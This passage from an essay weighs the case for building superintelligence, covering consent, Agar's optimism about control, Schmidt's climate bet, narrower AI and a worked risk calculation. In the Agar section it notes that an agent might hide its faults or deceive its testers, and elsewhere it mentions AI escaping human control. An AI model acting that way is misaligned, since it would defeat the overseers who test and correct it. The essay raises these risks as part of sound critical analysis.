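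Häggström also objects that a few companies or governments would decide whether to launch a superintelligence without the consent of everyone else who would bear the risk, whereas a heart patient decides whether to have surgery. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests differ, since the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. That makes consent more important, because no single launch date would suit everyone.

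### Agar's case against excessive caution

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Agar (2016) argues that people shouldn't delay AI merely because they don't yet know how to control a superintelligence. People can reasonably expect to solve some unsolved problems, such as making a car battery last longer, but not others, such as bringing back a live Tyrannosaurus. Agar puts controlling a superintelligence in the first group because he expects progress in AI to supply the solution.

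He bases this on how machines will probably learn to act in the world. Early AI agents will be clumsy, so people will notice when they misbehave and can reprogram them, as parents correct a child. By the time the agents are skilled, they will have had years of moral education, and there will be many of them to keep one another in check.

People have caught many AI agents misbehaving, which partly supports Agar. But people can correct only the misbehaviour they notice, and training could teach an agent to hide its faults instead of removing them. Unlike a better battery, an agent might also try to deceive the engineers who test it.

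Agar accepts that AI research creates a small new risk of extinction. He compares the research to jogging, which briefly raises the risk of a heart attack but is worth it for most healthy people. The benefits he has in mind include help with climate change and poverty, and CanceRx, an imagined program that would find patterns in data about cancer patients and their treatments. But a program that analyses cancer data doesn't have to be a superintelligence, or even an agent. If people can get such benefits from less dangerous machines, the benefits don't justify the extra risk of a superintelligence.

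### Schmidt's bet

In October 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, applied the optimistic claim to data centres. When an interviewer asked whether people could meet AI's energy needs without giving up climate goals, he replied that the world would miss the goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it", according to ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*. He added, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI* interprets this as an excuse for the technology industry's rising emissions.

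Schmidt may well be right that the world will miss its climate goals, but missing them by more means more warming. His explanation also counts against his bet, because if countries are failing for lack of organization, AI would help mainly by making clean technology cheap enough to spread without a treaty.

Elsayed-Ali (2025) reports that Google's carbon dioxide emissions have risen by 48% since 2019 and Microsoft's by 29% since 2020, largely because of data centres. This harm is already happening, whereas the benefits depend on all four premises being true. Accepting a certain harm for an uncertain benefit can still be justified, but only if the benefit is large enough and there is no less harmful way to get it. Running data centres on clean power would keep the chance of a breakthrough while avoiding much of the damage.

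Schmidt has since moved a little in this direction. *Big tech should power its own AI ambitions* (Schmidt, 2026) responds to a widespread belief that AI is raising Americans' electricity bills. If technology companies supplied their own power, that might protect households, but it would help the climate only if the power were clean.

### Narrower AI

Some critics of superintelligence want most of its benefits without building it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes that people refuse to build AGI or superintelligence and instead build many other kinds of AI as tools under human control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains why this might be safer. A narrow system can surpass people in its own field but is unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control. Developers could use a general AI that doesn't act on its own to produce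 training data for a narrow one, and leave subjects such as hacking and persuasion out of that data.

Narrow systems can also be better at their tasks than general ones. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system for predicting how proteins fold still benefits from concentrating on proteins, even as AI needs less expert knowledge about them. AlphaFold is strong evidence that a specialized system can make a major scientific contribution.

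The evidence from mathematics points the other way, since Claude, which helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, is a general model. Narrow tools also aren't always available. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) recommends them wherever they would work, but says that in many cases the data are missing, the task is too new or the tool would cost too much. Narrow AI can also be dangerous. A system that knew only virology couldn't take over the world, but it could help someone start a pandemic.

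Narrow AI could also weaken Bostrom's case for hurrying. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years without a superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years for better safety, since most people alive today would still be alive to benefit. He doubts that AI short of a superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials. But a superintelligence's treatments would probably need trials too, and his models assume that death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds.

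### Whether the promise protects companies

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects to how companies and governments use the claim. In *The AGI Mythology*, it calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because such a large promise takes priority over every other aim. The promise attracts investment, makes the current direction of AI seem inevitable and gives governments an excuse not to deal with the harm AI already does. The institute gives Schmidt's bet as an example, saying he makes climate change look like a problem that a technical fix will solve, which hides the need for international cooperation and for money to rebuild homes and house refugees.

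The AI Now Institute thinks warnings about extinction help the industry in much the same way as hopes for superintelligence, because both portray AI as immensely powerful and encourage a race with China. Davis also links the hope and the fear, but he objects that both exaggerate what intelligence can do.

A company can profit from a true promise as easily as from a false one, so none of this shows that the optimistic claim is wrong. The AI Now Institute also endorses the view that AI can only remix what people have made, which is hard to maintain now that AI has proved famous theorems. Its better point is that people who offered technical fixes in the past had to show how the technology would solve the problem, while someone who promises that a superintelligence will fix the climate doesn't have to say how.

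*How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) gives examples of companies benefiting in this way. In 2023 the White House and leading developers agreed on voluntary commitments that covered only models more powerful than any that existed. Altman proposed to Congress a licensing scheme that wouldn't apply to what his company's products could already do, and avoided hard questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy accepts that governments could in theory deal with both present and future problems, but thinks they have too little time and political capital to do so. The evidence that AI could become extremely capable is much stronger now than it was in 2023, but that doesn't excuse a company from responsibility for what it sells today.

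### A worked calculation

Suppose someone is considering a single disease and gives the four premises these invented probabilities:

- People can build the machine: 0.8.
- It outperforms the best humans: 0.7.
- Intelligence is the bottleneck: 0.5.
- People carry out the solution for everyone's benefit: 0.6.

If each figure assumes that the premises before it are true, the chance of success is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.168

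or about 17%. The chance that the machine exists and outperforms people is higher, at 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. In all of those cases it might cause a disaster, even if it never cured the disease.

Now suppose that building the machine costs 5 units of value and a disaster would cost 1,000. The expected value of building is

0.168 × benefit − 0.56 × chance of disaster × 1,000 − 5

where the chance of disaster assumes that the machine exists and outperforms people. Not building it has a value of zero. Waiting ten years loses a fifth of the benefit, because people suffer in the meantime, but allows time for safety research.

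| Benefit if it succeeds | Chance of disaster now | Chance after waiting | Value of building now | Value of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.5% | 6.2 | 5.6 | Build now |
| 100 | 5% | 1% | −16.2 | 2.8 | Wait |
| 100 | 5% | 4% | −16.2 | −14.0 | Don't build |
| 500 | 5% | 1% | 51.0 | 56.6 | Wait |
| 500 | 5% | 4% | 51.0 | 39.8 | Build now |

The chance of success is 17% in every row, but the best choice varies. Two people who agree completely about the four premises could still disagree about what to do, because they expect different results from safety research or value the benefit differently.

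Most decisions are also much smaller than whether to have a superintelligence. Suppose a government is deciding whether to approve a group of gas-powered data centres that would raise the chance of success from 17% to 18%. Only the extra percentage point counts in their favour, so if success is worth 100 units, the data centres add 1 unit of expected benefit to weigh against their emissions and any added risk. A carbon tax would hardly change the chance of success, so the promise of a superintelligence is a poor reason to reject the tax.

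### Too many doubts and too large a prize

Multiplying probabilities makes it easy to be too sceptical. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance of success have a combined chance of about 11%. A critic can therefore make almost any project look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps, and an enthusiast could make a disaster look impossible in the same way.

Each premise's probability has to assume that the earlier premises are true, because the premises tend to hold or fail together. The usual mistake is to judge each one separately. Suppose AI research is equally likely to go well or badly, and each of the four premises has a 90% chance of being true if it goes well and a 30% chance if it goes badly. Judged separately, each premise has a 60% chance, and multiplying the four figures gives 13%. The correct probability that all four are true is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.3⁴, which is 33%. A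 single probability of complete success also leaves out cases in which the machine helps without fully solving the problems.

The opposite mistake is to let an enormous benefit outweigh any doubt about achieving it. Häggström quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued cutting the risk of human extinction by one millionth of a percentage point at more than a hundred million lives. By the same arithmetic, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion lives is worth as much as saving a thousand people for certain, so whoever promised to save the most lives would always win the argument. But nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion chance from a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, and the project might be just as likely to destroy a quadrillion lives as to save them.

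A 17% chance isn't small enough to dismiss on these grounds. But the 1,400-year lifespan in Bostrom's simplest model has a similar effect, since it makes a 25% risk of extinction acceptable for a 1% chance of success. Bostrom recognizes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them. If someone valued 1,400 years only twice as much as 40, the highest risk worth accepting would fall from 97% to 50%, even if success guaranteed the longer life. His own adjustment for this is smaller and lengthens the recommended waits without changing the overall pattern.

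Bostrom's more modest advice from 2003 was to think seriously about superintelligence even if it has only a small chance of arriving soon. That is much easier to defend, because people can change their minds after studying the machine's dangers or planning how to share its benefits. They can't undo a launch that goes wrong, and most of the carbon dioxide from a gas-powered data centre will stay in the air for decades or longer, whether or not the breakthrough comes.
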